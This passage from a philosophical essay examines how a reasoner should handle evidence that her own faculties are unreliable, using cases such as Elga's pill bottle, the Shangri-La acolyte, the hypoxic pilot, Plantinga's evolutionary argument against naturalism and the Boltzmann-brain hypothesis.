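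Critics object that Wright's proposal confuses what is useful with what is likely to be true. It may be sensible to trust my memory because I could do nothing without it, but that is not evidence that my memory works. Wright himself discusses the leaching problem. If I have no evidence that my memory works, then for all I can tell it may not, and it would be odd if the beliefs I build on it were any less risky. The proposal may also permit too much, since a community that consults an oracle about everything might claim entitlement to trust the oracle.

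The leaching problem seems the most serious of these for a defence of certainty. Wright's entitlement permits a person to trust, and trust is compatible with risk. I can trust a bridge enough to walk across it without being willing to bet my house against a penny that it will hold. Someone with credence 1 that it will hold should accept that bet. Entitlement also lapses when a person gets a reason to doubt. The woman may have been entitled to trust her eyes when she picked up the bottle, but she is no longer entitled to trust them about its label.

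Bayesians can express the same idea more modestly. In his conversation with Carroll, Elga says the standard view is that we do not rule out hypotheses such as being a deceived brain in a vat. We give them low credence at first because they are intrinsically implausible, and our credence stays low because our evidence is compatible both with them and with ordinary life. If I start with a credence of one in a million in such a hypothesis, and it predicts my experience exactly as well as the ordinary hypothesis does, my credence stays at one in a million. If that low prior is reasonable, this can justify great confidence in my eyesight, but not credence 1.

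### The faculties the inference still uses

The woman does not trust the label, but she still trusts some of her own faculties. She has to notice that she seems to see a label that reads "Labelscramble", and she has to remember the setup, including what she assumed about the bottle. She also has to calculate, or at least see that no other explanation is left. Labelscramble does not impair these abilities, but a more destructive drug might.

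Suppose the drug also makes people misjudge their own experience, so that they think they are seeing text when they are not. She can then fall back on weaker evidence, such as being inclined to judge that she seems to see the label. She will have to reconsider every probability, because she may have ruled out that she would seem to see the label without having taken the drug, but not that she would be inclined to judge that she seems to see it without having taken the drug. However weak the evidence she falls back on, she still relies on some awareness of her own state of mind.

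If the drug affects memory, her certainty is in more immediate danger, because it depends on assumptions she has to remember. Suppose her credence that she has misremembered the setup is 0.01, and that if she has, the chance of seeing this label without having taken the drug is 1 in 100,000. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 10 million, which equals the chance that she took the drug and then hallucinated the label. A one per cent doubt about her memory therefore reduces her credence in L from 1 to about one half.

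That is no reason to distrust memory in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* describes memory of past episodes as generative, meaning that people do not simply retrieve a stored copy, but it finds little evidence that this usually makes memory less accurate. A small chance of misremembering hardly matters for most purposes, but it matters here because it makes rival explanations possible again, and the event they compete with was itself very improbable.

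If the drug damaged her ability to calculate, she would have a different problem. Bayes' theorem would still determine what credence her evidence supports, but she could no longer be sure she had worked it out correctly. The instability argument regains some of its force here. If she calculates that she has certainly taken the drug, and the drug makes people miscalculate, she has reason to doubt the result. She could treat the result as she treated the label, and ask how likely she was to reach it with and without the drug. That might bring her to a stable, middling credence, but she would have to use the same damaged ability to work it out.

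### Whether the circularity is a fallacy

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, following the philosopher William Alston, calls an argument epistemically circular if it defends the reliability of a source of belief with premises that come from that source. The pill bottle inference is not circular in this sense, because the woman uses her impression of the label to argue that her reading is unreliable, and her premise is only that the impression occurred. Her reasoning is circular when she tries to show that her memory of the setup is sound or that she calculated correctly, because she has to remember and calculate to do so. Alston thought that nobody can justify a belief in the reliability of perception, memory or reasoning without this kind of circularity.

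Philosophers disagree about how bad this is. Bondy, in *Against epistemic circularity*, tentatively concludes that such arguments are never legitimate. Michael Bergmann considers a circle vicious if the believer has, or should have, doubts about the belief it supports, and harmless otherwise. On his view, most people could rely on memory to check their memory, but someone who has just read that she may have taken a drug that destroys memory could not.

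Elga cites William Talbott's treatment of a similar case as close in spirit to his own. In 2020, Talbott argued that circularity as such is not a fallacy. He thinks some circular reasoning is irrational, but not because it is circular. He contrasts two pictures of reasoning. On the inferential picture, justification passes from premises to conclusions, so a conclusion that supports its own premises has no independent support. On the equilibrium picture, which he prefers, a person adjusts all her beliefs together until they fit her total evidence. One of his examples is someone reasoning about the reliability of her own memory. We rely on memory to do this whenever we notice that it is getting worse, since we have to remember the mistakes, and that seems perfectly sensible.

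In a familiar example of bad circular reasoning, a driver who has no other information about her fuel looks at the gauge every morning, believes what it shows, and notes that the gauge was right again. After a month she concludes that it is very reliable. We can explain her mistake without appealing to circularity. She would have recorded the same perfect score if the gauge had been stuck or random, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and she has learned nothing about its reliability. But if an X-ray machine produces a picture of a fried egg, that does count against the machine, because a working one would almost certainly have shown something else.

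The equilibrium picture may allow too many equilibria. Someone who has always been certain that every label is a hallucination may hold beliefs that fit together perfectly. Talbott accepts that fit need not be the only requirement on rational belief. He points to Susan Haack's comparison of justification with a crossword, whose entries must fit both each other and the clues. If he is right, the woman may use her memory when she assesses her memory. But even a perfect fit among her beliefs will not by itself rule out a mislabelled bottle.

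### The apple and the pill bottle

Dogramaci (2019), in *Does my total evidence support that I'm a Boltzmann Brain?*, argues that a circle of this kind can protect the evidence it seems to threaten. He starts with a man who sees an apple on a table during a drug trial in which 90% of subjects received a hallucinogen and the rest a placebo. The man should conclude that he is probably hallucinating, even if the apple is real. He cannot justifiably reason that he sees an apple, so his experience is genuine, so he must have had the placebo. If there was an even chance of a real apple on the table, his credence that he had the drug should rise from 0.9 to about 0.95, because everyone on the drug sees an apple and only half of those on the placebo do.

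Dogramaci asks why someone who learns from physics that vast numbers of Boltzmann brains exist should not reason in the same way and conclude that she is one. The order of the information can't explain the difference, because a man who saw the apple before hearing about the trial would also have to stop relying on what he saw. Dogramaci answers that the man's belief about the trial is independent of the apple, whereas the belief that one is a Boltzmann brain would depend entirely on ordinary science, so nobody can reach it while discarding that science. He concludes that the science must remain part of her evidence, along with its implication that she has an ordinary human body on Earth.

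Elga devised the pill bottle case as a counterpart to the apple case. In the pill bottle case, the suspicion does depend on the doubtful faculty. The woman plainly should not go on trusting her reading of the label, so that dependence does not protect her evidence. Elga agrees with Dogramaci that it would be unreasonable for her to become confident of the self-undermining conclusion, at least when it has many rivals. But that does not mean she may keep trusting the source. She can become confident that something is wrong without knowing what.

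This seems a good answer to the claim that dependence always protects the evidence, though Dogramaci says he has no general theory of when a person must set evidence aside. The pill bottle case also differs from his in a way that might matter, because the woman who stops trusting the label can still use everything else she knows about drugs, pharmacies and eyesight to compare the fishy hypotheses. Someone who doubts all of science and nearly all her memories has very little left to use. Elga grants that it is hard to say what her credences should be once she has set all that aside, and that there may be no definite answer.

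## Allowing for failures of memory and reasoning

The woman with the pill bottle can work around a doubtful label because she still trusts her memory and her ability to calculate. The acolyte in Shangri-La can't rely on part of her memory. In Frank Arntzenius's original story, which Wolfgang Schwarz quotes in the talk *I'm certain that I went by the Mountains*, people may enter the city only if they will no longer know, once inside, which path they took. Those who come by route A therefore get a false memory of route B. If the acolyte's credence in B should fall from 1 at the gate to 1/2 inside, as many philosophers think, she needs a rule other than simple conditionalization.

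### Setting a memory aside

She should not just go back to the credences she had before the journey, even though her credence in B was also 1/2 then. Elga shows why by adding a detail to the story. The acolyte also tossed a coin to decide whether to sing about peace or about joy on the way, and sang about peace. Nobody tampers with memories of songs, so she has no reason to doubt this one. But if she went back to all her old credences, she would be only 50 per cent confident that she sang about peace.

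Elga proposes that someone who doubts her memory of B "bracket", or set aside, her trust in that memory and keep the rest of her present credences. The remaining credences need not be ones she ever held. She then uses them to judge how likely B is, given that she seems to remember it. In general, when someone has reason to distrust a faculty, her credence in a claim should equal her bracketed credence in that claim, given that the faculty produced the output it did.

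Let M be the fact that she seems to remember coming by B. Her bracketed credences in A and B are 1/2 each, and she is sure to have the memory either way, so

P(B | M) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/2.

Elga also considers a version in which only a random 30 per cent of travellers by A get the false memory. The acolyte's memory of B is then some evidence that she came by B, since most travellers by A remember A. The last term in the denominator becomes 1/2 × 0.3, and her credence in B should be 10/13, or about 0.77. If only one traveller by A in a million gets the false memory, her credence should be about 0.999999. It should be exactly 1 only if she gives zero credence to coming by A and remembering B.

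Bracketing works only if a person has beliefs left to reason with. The acolyte doubts her memory of the route because she remembers what happens to people who come by A. If she had to bracket that memory too, she would lose her reason for doubting her memory of the route. Cosmologies that imply random memories cast doubt on nearly all of a person's core beliefs at once, and Elga is not sure that bracketing yields any verdict in that case.

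Elga illustrates the difficulty with a story by Ned Markosian. A man walking down the street hears the birdsong break off with a scratch, like a needle on a record. Two alien voices discuss their experiment on a brain in a vat, and one tells the other to take its tentacle off a button. Then the birdsong resumes. The man should conclude that something is wrong, but a brief seizure or a prank by friends with loudspeakers would explain it well enough. Even if the voices came back regularly and doctors found nothing, Elga doubts that the man should be very confident that he is a brain in a vat, because many other kinds of total deception would explain the voices equally well.

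Schwarz disagrees that the acolyte's credence should always fall. In *Shangri La Variations*, he supposes that a traveller wants her credences to be as accurate as possible and can choose at the gate how they will change as she walks through. She is confident of her route and expects no surprising evidence inside, so she should plan to stay confident.

We can compare the plans by measuring inaccuracy as the squared distance between a credence and the truth, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0. At the gate, the acolyte expects a credence of 1 in B to have an inaccuracy of 0, and a credence of 1/2 to have an inaccuracy of 0.25. Before she tosses the coin, however, she expects a credence of 1/2 to be more accurate. If she plans to be certain of B whenever she remembers B, her inaccuracy is equally likely to be 0 or 1, for an average of 0.5, while a credence of 1/2 would again give her 0.25.

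The disagreement is therefore about whether the evidence she had at the gate still counts once she is inside, which is the question Schwarz raised in his talk. That evidence was better than what she has now, but she can no longer tell that she had it. Someone who came by A and tried to stay as confident as she had been at the gate would become certain of the wrong route, and it would feel exactly the same to her. This favours a credence of 1/2 as a rule that a person inside the city can follow, even though this acolyte would be closer to the truth if she stayed certain.

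The forum post *Person moments make sense of anthropics* denies that Arntzenius's cases require departing from conditionalization. If we treat the acolyte inside the city as a new reasoner, who starts from a prior and conditionalizes on the evidence she has at that moment, she reaches 1/2 by the ordinary rule. But we still need to say which prior she should start from, and bracketing is one way to choose it.

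### Trusting one's future beliefs

At the gate, the acolyte knows that her credence in B will soon be 1/2, yet she remains certain of B. She thereby violates Bas van Fraassen's principle of reflection, which Christensen (2007), in *Epistemic Self-Respect*, writes as

p0(A | p1(A) = n) = n,

where p0 is the agent's present credence and p1 is her credence at some later time. On the supposition that she will later have credence n in A, she should have credence n in A now. She should treat her future self as most people treat a weather forecaster whom they consider an expert.

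The exception for people who expect their faculties to get worse covers two well-known kinds of case. Christensen pointed out in 1991 that if I expect to take a drug that will convince me I can fly, I should not become more confident now that I will be able to. In the same year, William Talbott noted that the principle also fails when people expect to forget things. I know that I had eggs for breakfast today, and knowing that I will be only moderately confident of this in a year gives me no reason to doubt it now.

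Van Fraassen had defended the principle with a Dutch book argument, which is meant to show that anyone who breaks a rule will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. The acolyte would accept such bets. At the gate she would pay a pound for a ticket that pays a pound if she came by B, and inside she would sell it for fifty pence. She would lose fifty pence whichever way she came.

*Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (Rescorla 2016) explains that a similar argument with bets at different times is one of the main supports for conditionalization. Some philosophers conclude from the exceptions to reflection that something must be wrong with all such arguments. Others look for a difference between the two arguments. Briggs distinguishes Dutch books that reveal incoherence from those that reveal self-doubt. This distinction fits the acolyte well, because her credences at the gate do not conflict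 with one another, but she expects her later credence to be worse, so it would be sensible for her to give the ticket to a friend to look after.

Reflection is much more plausible for someone who is sure that she will forget nothing and will change her mind only by conditionalizing on true evidence. Her present credence must then equal the average of her possible future credences, weighted by how likely she is to have each. For example, if her credence that a bone is broken is 0.3, and an X-ray will change it to either 0.9 or 0.1, she must think there is a one in four chance that it will become 0.9. This need not hold for someone who expects a drug or a blow to the head to change her beliefs, so she does not have to adopt those beliefs in advance.

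### How far one can believe oneself to be wrong

Distrusting one's present beliefs is harder than distrusting one's future beliefs. Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, imagines a neurologist who has seen many tests of a device that makes people believe their brains are in a certain state if and only if their brains are not in that state. The neurologist is confident that his own brain is not in the state. Once someone puts the device on his head and switches it on, he has excellent evidence that whatever he now believes about whether his brain is in that state is wrong.

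An anti-expert is someone whose beliefs about a subject tend to be wrong. Egan and Elga proved limits on how far a person can reasonably count herself as one. In a simple version of the result, an agent's credences obey the laws of probability, and she is certain, correctly, that her credence in A is x. She is wrong about A if A is true and x is below 1/2, or if A is false and x is at least 1/2.

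1. Suppose x is below 1/2. She is certain of this, so in her view she is wrong only if A is true. Her credence that she is wrong is therefore x, which is less than 1/2.
2. Suppose instead that x is at least 1/2. In her view she is then wrong only if A is false, so her credence that she is wrong is 1 − x, which is at most 1/2.
3. Her credence that she is wrong therefore cannot exceed 1/2, and it equals 1/2 only if x does.

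There are only two answers, so if she came to think that hers was probably wrong, she would already have switched to the other. If she learns that a faculty is reliably wrong, she can use its output in reverse, as she could with a compass that always points south. If she learns instead that it is random, its output is no use to her, and she may be left undecided.

Christensen reports that Egan and Elga measured inaccuracy with the Brier score, the average squared distance between credences and truth values. Someone who knows that her credence in A is x expects a squared error of x(1 − x)² + (1 − x)x², which simplifies to x(1 − x) and is never more than 1/4. So she cannot coherently expect her beliefs about any subject to be less accurate on average than if she had given every proposition a credence of 1/2.

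The result still allows someone to think badly of her own past judgement. Egan and Elga describe a geologist, Professor X, who studies the record of a Professor Z and finds that Z's views on geology are highly inaccurate. Then she discovers that she is Professor Z. She can accept that her record is dreadful, but that record is evidence that her present views are mistaken, so she should revise them.

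It is also compatible with thinking that one is wrong about something. If a person has credence 0.9 in each of ten unrelated claims, she should have credence of about 0.65 that at least one of them is false, even though she thinks each one is probably true.

The result also depends on the agent knowing her own credences. Suppose a woman's credence that her brother is lying is 0.9, but she is certain that this credence is 0.2. She then thinks she is wrong if he is lying, so her credence that she is wrong is 0.9. Her credences obey the laws of probability, but she is badly mistaken about what they are.

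Christensen argues that even a perfectly rational agent should not be certain what her credences are, since anyone can make mistakes about that. For example, he says, if reputable psychologists told him that he probably had a hidden credence of about 0.0001 that he was the Messiah, he should take them seriously. But even supposing that he had that credence, he would think the chance that he was the Messiah was less than one in a million, because many more people believe to some degree that they are the Messiah than actually are. He can coherently regard the credence as far too high because he is not sure that he has it.

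The same attitude makes him incoherent if he is nearly sure what his credence is. Suppose his credence that tomorrow will be sunny is 0.8, and he is 90 per cent sure that it is. He also thinks he is too optimistic about the weather, so that if his credence is 0.8, the chance of sun is only 0.6. Together, the last two attitudes require a credence in sun of between 0.54 and 0.64, but his is 0.8. Christensen adds that it matters little that the credences are his own. If his wife's credences about the weather happened to match his, and he knew what they were, coherence would require him to respect hers in the same way.

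Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, argues that it can be rational for people like us to consider ourselves anti-experts, and describes cases in which doing so makes a real person more rational. This is compatible with the mathematics, because real people are neither fully coherent nor fully aware of what they believe. The neurologist is a harder case. If he is coherent and knows what he believes, he cannot be more than 50 per cent confident that the device is working on him, however well it did in the trials. Christensen says it is not clear what the neurologist should believe.

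### The oxygen-starved pilot

The pilot who learns that thin air may have affected her judgement has less extreme evidence against herself, because it suggests only that she is unreliable. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* gives a precise version of her case. She is flying cargo from London to Philadelphia when her employer asks whether she has enough fuel to fly on to Los Angeles nonstop. Her initial credence that she does is 0.5. She reads the gauges, knowing that they strongly support either "enough" or "not enough". She correctly works out that they support "enough", and becomes confident that she has enough fuel.

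A few minutes later, ground control tells her that she has been suffering from hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. Pilots with hypoxia feel normal but do no better than chance when they evaluate readings of this kind. In fact she does not have hypoxia, but she has every reason to believe ground control. How confident should she now be that she can reach Los Angeles?

Christensen thinks that her credence should return to roughly 0.5. She can get this answer by treating her own judgement as the reading of an instrument. Suppose her credence in "enough" before consulting an instrument is p, and the instrument has probability r of being right whichever answer is true. If it indicates "enough", her new credence should be

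pr / [pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)].

When p is 0.5, this equals r, so her confidence should match the instrument's expected reliability. When r is 0.5, it equals p, so if the instrument is no better than a coin toss, her confidence should return to what it was before she read it. If the pilot's credence was 0.8 before she looked at the gauges, it should return to 0.8.

The best argument for reducing confidence is that we would think it reckless not to. In one of Christensen's examples, a junior doctor becomes less confident of a diagnosis he has just made when a nurse reminds him that he has been awake for 36 hours. The patient's symptoms have not changed, but it would be odd for the doctor to give that as a reason for staying as confident as he was.

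Christensen argues that even a flawless reasoner should respond to such evidence. Suppose all bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull. It follows that Ferdinand is not a bull. Christensen imagines being confident of this and then hearing that his coffee contained a drug. About 80 per cent of people are susceptible to it, and they almost always get such puzzles wrong while feeling normal. He thinks his confidence in his answer should fall sharply. If the drug always misled susceptible people and never affected anyone else, his credence should fall to about 0.2, even if he was in fact immune.

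The drawback is that he would then have a low credence in something that follows logically from what he was told. Christensen accepts that heeding evidence of this kind can force an agent to fall short of another ideal. He also points out that the relevance of such evidence depends on who has it. A friend who knows everything about the coffee but did not drink any can remain confident of the answer.

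On the opposing view, the pilot should follow the first-order evidence, which here means the readings. Before take-off, she would have said that the amount of oxygen reaching her brain does not affect what given readings imply about the fuel. If the readings make it 95 per cent likely that she has enough fuel, they still do so after the call. A pilot who conditionalizes from the credences she had before take-off will therefore ignore ground control.

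Maria Lasonen-Aarnio strengthened this view in 2014 with an argument about rules. Suppose a correct rule specifies what to believe on any evidence. We could add an exception for people who have evidence that they misapplied it. But that only makes a more complicated rule, and people can get evidence that they misapplied that one too. If every such warning required another exception, we would never reach a rule that anyone could simply follow. On her view, a pilot who stays confident may believe what the evidence supports, but we criticise the pilot because a habit of ignoring such warnings would lead her into serious error in most similar cases.

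Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, attacks a principle that he thinks underlies many of the views on the other side, namely that once someone has judged what her evidence supports, the judgement replaces the evidence, which then has no further weight of its own. If he is right to reject it, the pilot's gauge readings still count as evidence, in addition to the fact that she judged, perhaps unreliably, that the fuel was sufficient.

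The pilot still has the readings, but she has to interpret them. In 2018 Miriam Schoenfield distinguished between how accurate a person would be if she conformed to a rule and how accurate she would be if she planned to follow it but might get it wrong. Suppose again that the readings make "enough" 95 per cent likely. A pilot who conforms to them has credence 0.95 and an expected squared error of about 0.05. A hypoxic pilot who plans to follow them will get them backwards half the time. When she does, her credence is 0.05 and her expected error is about 0.86, so her average expected error is about 0.45. If she plans to return to 0.5, her expected error is 0.25.

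This seems a good reason for the pilot to return to 0.5, since she is choosing a plan and cannot make herself conform to the readings just by intending to. But it doesn't show that the readings support 0.5. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* also raises a problem for the usual explanation of why she should return to 0.5. If a rational prior already settles what the readings support, it is hard to see how she can rationally be uncertain about what they support and treat her judgement of it as an instrument. The paper sketches an alternative in which she still treats her reasoning as an instrument without being uncertain about what rationality requires.

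One could also hold that what a person should believe can differ from what she should think her evidence supports. Philosophers call this mismatch epistemic akrasia. Timothy Williamson argued in 2014 that someone can know something even though it is very improbable on her evidence that she knows it. His argument works best with the example of a clock that has no numbers on its face.

Suppose a clock's minute hand moves in jumps of one minute, and a woman can tell its position only to within one minute either way. The hand is at 20, so her evidence leaves 19, 20 and 21 open, and she can be certain that it is at one of these. But if it were at 19, her evidence would leave 18, 19 and 20 open, and she could not be certain that it was at 19, 20 or 21. The same is true if it were at 21. So her evidence makes the claim certain only if the hand is at exactly 20, and if the three positions are equally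 likely, the probability of that is 1/3. If she could tell the position only to within ten minutes, the corresponding probability would be 1/21.

So she can have credence 1 in a claim while thinking it unlikely that her evidence justifies credence 1. Her doubt is harmless because the claim is true at every position she has left open. The pilot, by contrast, may well run out of fuel if she misread the gauges. Christensen thinks the pilot should lower her confidence, but he also argued in 2024 that akratic beliefs can be rational. Elga likewise avoids a general rule against akrasia when he discusses the instability argument. He needs only the narrower claim that someone who is confident her memories are random cannot reasonably be confident of what she seems to remember.

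These positions differ most over certainty. If Lasonen-Aarnio is right, someone who has validly proved a theorem may remain certain of it even if she has strong evidence that she cannot reason properly. Christensen would say that she should lose her certainty.

### Evolution and the reliability of every faculty

So far, the pilot has been able to trust her understanding of what ground control says. If hypoxia impaired that too, she would have to doubt the message that made her doubt her calculation. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga offered an argument with this structure about all our faculties together in *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993) and refined it in later books. He objects to combining evolution with naturalism, the view that there is no God or anything like God, but not to evolution itself. Let N be the claim that naturalism is true and that our faculties evolved, and let R be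 the claim that those faculties are reliable.

1. P(R | N) is low, or else nobody can say what it is.
2. Anyone who believes N and sees this has a defeater for R.
3. A defeater for R is also a defeater for everything else she believes, because all her beliefs come from her faculties.
4. N is one of those beliefs.
5. So anyone who believes N and sees that step 1 is true cannot rationally go on believing N.

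The argument for step 1 begins with the fact that natural selection favours useful behaviour, whatever beliefs cause it. Plantinga imagines a prehistoric man called Paul who wants to be eaten by a tiger. Whenever he sees one, he decides that it is unlikely to eat him and runs off to look for one that is more likely to. He survives despite his terrible wish and false beliefs. Plantinga adds that if a belief is a structure in the brain, it may well cause behaviour through its physical properties alone, in which case selection would not act on whether its content is true.

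In that case, he thinks, we should assume that any given belief is about as likely to be false as true. He calculates that a creature with 1,000 independent beliefs, each with a 1/2 probability of being true, would have less than a 10^-58 chance of being right about three quarters of them.

The figure depends heavily on the assumption that beliefs are true or false independently of one another. Thousands of an animal's beliefs about where things are will be true or false together, depending on whether its eyes work. Critics also doubt that Paul would survive long. His false belief saves him only because it happens to fit his strange wish, and he will need beliefs about food, cliffs and other people that fit his other wishes. Many naturalists also hold that what a brain state represents depends on what normally causes it. If a state counts as a belief about tigers partly because tigers usually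 produce it, then its content and its usefulness are not independent. These replies make it plausible that evolved creatures would have fairly reliable beliefs about their surroundings, but they offer much less assurance about metaphysical beliefs, including naturalism.

Even if P(R | N) is low, step 2 does not follow automatically. Branden Fitelson and Elliott Sober objected in 1998 that people who believe N also have other evidence, and should judge R by all of it. Most people do not speak Finnish, but that gives a Finn no reason to doubt that she does. Plantinga answers that the other evidence for R comes from the faculties in question. He compares the believer in N to someone who learns that he has taken a drug that makes nearly everyone's faculties unreliable. That person could not reassure himself by remembering that he did well on a test after taking the drug, because he would have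 to trust that memory.

The comparison is fair only if believing N is enough like having taken the drug. Someone who takes the drug learns of a specific event that usually ruins people's faculties, and he may have learned of the drug's effects before he took it. If N is true, it has always been true, and we have only been able to test people with ordinary human faculties. Michael Bergmann argues that a naturalist can also have support for R that does not consist of other beliefs, since trust in one's faculties is part of common sense, and that this support can remain even if P(R | N) is low.

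The most direct reply is that doubting everything includes doubting the argument that led to the doubt. To reach step 5, the naturalist has to follow the steps, remember them and judge that the probability is low. If she stops trusting her faculties, she can no longer trust her acceptance of step 1, and without step 1 she has no reason to doubt her faculties.

Plantinga anticipated this and said that she would then go round in a loop. When she loses her reason for doubt, she trusts her faculties again, and when she trusts them, she finds the argument convincing again. In his view this does not rescue her, because she never finds an independent reason for trusting her faculties. He could also say that he is not asking anyone to start by doubting her faculties. He trusts his own and uses them to show that the naturalist's beliefs do not fit together, just as one can refute a theory by assuming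 it and deriving an absurd result.

If the argument is understood as a refutation of this kind, it survives the reply, but step 2 must then hold for a person who is using her faculties normally, which Fitelson, Sober and Bergmann dispute. If it is understood as a reason for the naturalist to doubt everything, it is much weaker, because going round in a loop does not give her a credence. The woman with the pill bottle escapes a similar loop by setting aside her trust in the label and comparing explanations of what she seems to see. A person who sets aside every faculty has nothing left to make the comparison with, so she cannot arrive at a credence in R, high or low. Plantinga concludes only that the naturalist should withhold belief in R. She could not use his argument to become certain that her faculties are unreliable, because the more confident of that she became, the less reason she would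 have to accept his estimate of the probability.

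## Judging whether one is a Boltzmann brain

Plantinga's argument casts doubt on all of a person's faculties at once and provides almost no numbers to reason with. The hypothesis that one is a Boltzmann brain casts doubt on nearly as much, but it comes from physics, and physicists can estimate how often such brains form and how long a universe would need to produce them. So we can at least try to calculate what someone should believe, although philosophers disagree about which calculation is right.

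### Where the brains would come from

A gas spreads evenly through a box because nearly all possible arrangements of its molecules are even. But the molecules keep moving at random, so they can all end up on one side. If a box contains 100 molecules, the chance of finding all of them in the left half at a given moment is about 1 in 10^30, but someone who watched for long enough would see it happen. In general, the probability of a fluctuation that lowers entropy by ΔS is proportional to e^(−ΔS), so small fluctuations vastly outnumber large ones.

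According to Carroll, Boltzmann suggested in 1896 that the universe as a whole might be in equilibrium, the state of highest entropy, and that we live in a region that has fluctuated away from it. Arthur Eddington saw a problem with this idea in 1931. A fluctuation just big enough to contain an observer is far more common than one that contains a galaxy, so if a fluctuation produced us, we should expect disorder everywhere we have not yet looked. In 2004 Andreas Albrecht and Lorenzo Sorbo extended the argument, concluding that the most common observer would be a bare brain in otherwise empty surroundings, which they named a Boltzmann brain.

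Cosmologists had little reason to worry about this while they expected the universe either to collapse or to thin out to nothing. But in 1998 astronomers found that its expansion is accelerating. The simplest explanation is that empty space contains a constant amount of energy. If so, the universe will end up nearly empty, but quantum theory implies that it will stay about 10^-29 degrees above absolute zero. If it lasts forever in that state, it will be much like Boltzmann's box of gas.

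Carroll estimates that a brain forming out of this thin radiation would lower the entropy by about 10^66, so brains form at a rate of around e^(−10^66). He then compares two universes the size of the region we can observe. Universe A lasts only about as long as ours has so far, while Universe B lasts e^(10^122) seconds, long enough to return close to any earlier state. Each contains between 10^11 and 10^124 ordinary observers, depending on how common life and simulated minds are. Universe A should contain no Boltzmann brains, and Universe B should contain about e^(10^122), because 10^66 is negligible compared with 10^122. Estimates of this kind nearly always come out at one extreme or the other, so the exact definition of a brain hardly matters.

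On a planet that orbits a star, evolution produces brains far more easily than chance does. But in a universe that has already reached equilibrium, the planet and star would themselves have to arise from a random fluctuation. That would require a much larger fall in entropy than producing a single brain, so lone brains would appear sooner.

*Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, and the second law* (2025) notes that much of the dispute keeps to classical physics. Whether our universe resembles A or B, however, depends partly on quantum theory. Kimberly Boddy, Carroll and Jason Pollack argue that empty space eventually settles into a quantum state that never changes, in which nothing fluctuates and no brains form. Lisa Dyson, Matthew Kleban and Leonard Susskind argue that if only finitely many independent states are available, the universe can never settle completely.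 Empty space could also decay and end everything before many brains had formed. *Time's Arrow and Self-Locating Probability* (2020) points out that even a theory with a low-entropy beginning can imply that most observers with our experiences are Boltzmann brains, because so much time comes afterwards.

### The two-step argument

The sceptical argument starts from a cosmology, accepted on ordinary scientific evidence, in which the vast majority of beings with exactly your evidence are Boltzmann brains. Its other premise is that you should consider yourself equally likely to be any of those beings. The conclusion is that you are almost certainly a Boltzmann brain.

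Philosophers call the principle behind the second step Center Indifference. In David Builes's version, if your evidence leaves open two positions in the same possible world, you should give them equal credence. Pittard's *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge* gives the example of a world that will contain 1,000 beings with your present experience, 999 of them Boltzmann brains. Supposing that you live in that world, your credence that you are one of the 999 should be 0.999. The argument for the principle is that both positions are in the same world, so we cannot prefer one because it makes the world simpler or better explained. Someone who thinks her evidence includes the fact that she is sitting on a chair can reject this application, because a brain in the void is not sitting on a chair. Most philosophers in the recent debate set that view aside and assume that evidence consists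 of how things seem.

Having a body is little evidence that one is not a Boltzmann brain. In a dialogue Carroll invents, a scientist says he can see that he is not a disembodied brain. His colleague answers that chance also produces brains with bodies, offices and telescopes, and that in a universe of type B most people who see an office around them are fluctuations too. The first scientist then proposes to look again at the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, which would almost certainly have gone if his surroundings were a random fluctuation. He waits a second, looks, and finds it still there. But in a universe of type B, most people who seem to remember passing this test are also fluctuations.

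### Ruling such universes out in advance

Carroll rejects the simplest argument that he does not live in universe B, which is that he would be a Boltzmann brain there and he is not one, because he has no observation showing that he is not a fluctuation with these exact memories. He objects instead that a theory of this kind cannot be both true and justifiably believed, since if it is true, our reasons for believing it most likely arose in our heads by chance.

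He concludes that we should refuse to consider such theories and give them a prior probability of zero "or at least very close to it". He would reject the whole cosmology, not just the idea that he is one of its Boltzmann brains. It seems to him like cheating to accept the cosmology while assuming that one is among its few ordinary observers, because no observer in it could tell that she was ordinary.

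A prior of nearly zero is safer than one of exactly zero, because no evidence can raise the latter. If the microwave background vanished tomorrow and the stars began to go out, we should want to be able to take a fluctuating universe seriously. Carroll doubts that evidence could ever noticeably lower our credence in such a universe, but that is a reason to start with a low credence, not a credence of zero.

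Elga has a different worry, which also applies to a prior close to zero. People might one day create vast numbers of simulated minds with false memories, and a rule against theories that undermine our evidence should cover those minds as well as Boltzmann brains. If the rule excludes every hypothesis on which people might create such minds, it excludes many futures in which nobody creates them and nobody is deceived. The rule could instead exclude only hypotheses on which somebody does create them.

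Humanity could then set up sensors that will trigger the creation of a huge population of deceived minds if and only if a nuclear war starts. The rule implies that we can be almost certain this population will never exist. We must therefore expect either that something will mysteriously stop every attempt to build this system, or that we will build it and there will never be a nuclear war. The same method would seem to prevent anything else that a sensor can detect, which is absurd.

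Carroll could restrict his rule to natural fluctuations. But his reason for the rule is that we cannot do science if we have no right to trust our evidence, and that applies equally to simulated people. Elga calls his own worry far from decisive, but it shows that Carroll's proposal affects what we should expect of the future, and so is more than a harmless convention for choosing between cosmologies.

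### Two hypotheses compared

In his 2025 paper, Elga asks what happens if we exclude nothing and apply Bayes' theorem. He grants the indifference step. If it were wrong, someone in a large universe could still be confident that she is human, so she could accept the cosmology and trust her evidence, and there would be no instability to explain. He then compares two hypotheses. On SmallHuman, the universe is too small to contain Boltzmann brains and you are an ordinary human. On LargeBB, the universe is large and you are one of its many Boltzmann brains.

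Let E be everything you now experience, including your apparent memories of reading that cosmologists favour a large universe. As invented numbers, suppose each hypothesis has a prior of about one half and there are 10^20 different experiences a human might have. People in a small universe would not often get evidence that it is large, so suppose also that E is a million times less likely for them than the average human experience. The probability of E given SmallHuman is then 10^-26. If Boltzmann brains had only the experiences a human might have, and had them all equally often, the probability of E given LargeBB would be 10^-20. The likelihood ratio would then favour LargeBB by a million to one, and you should be nearly certain that you are a Boltzmann brain.

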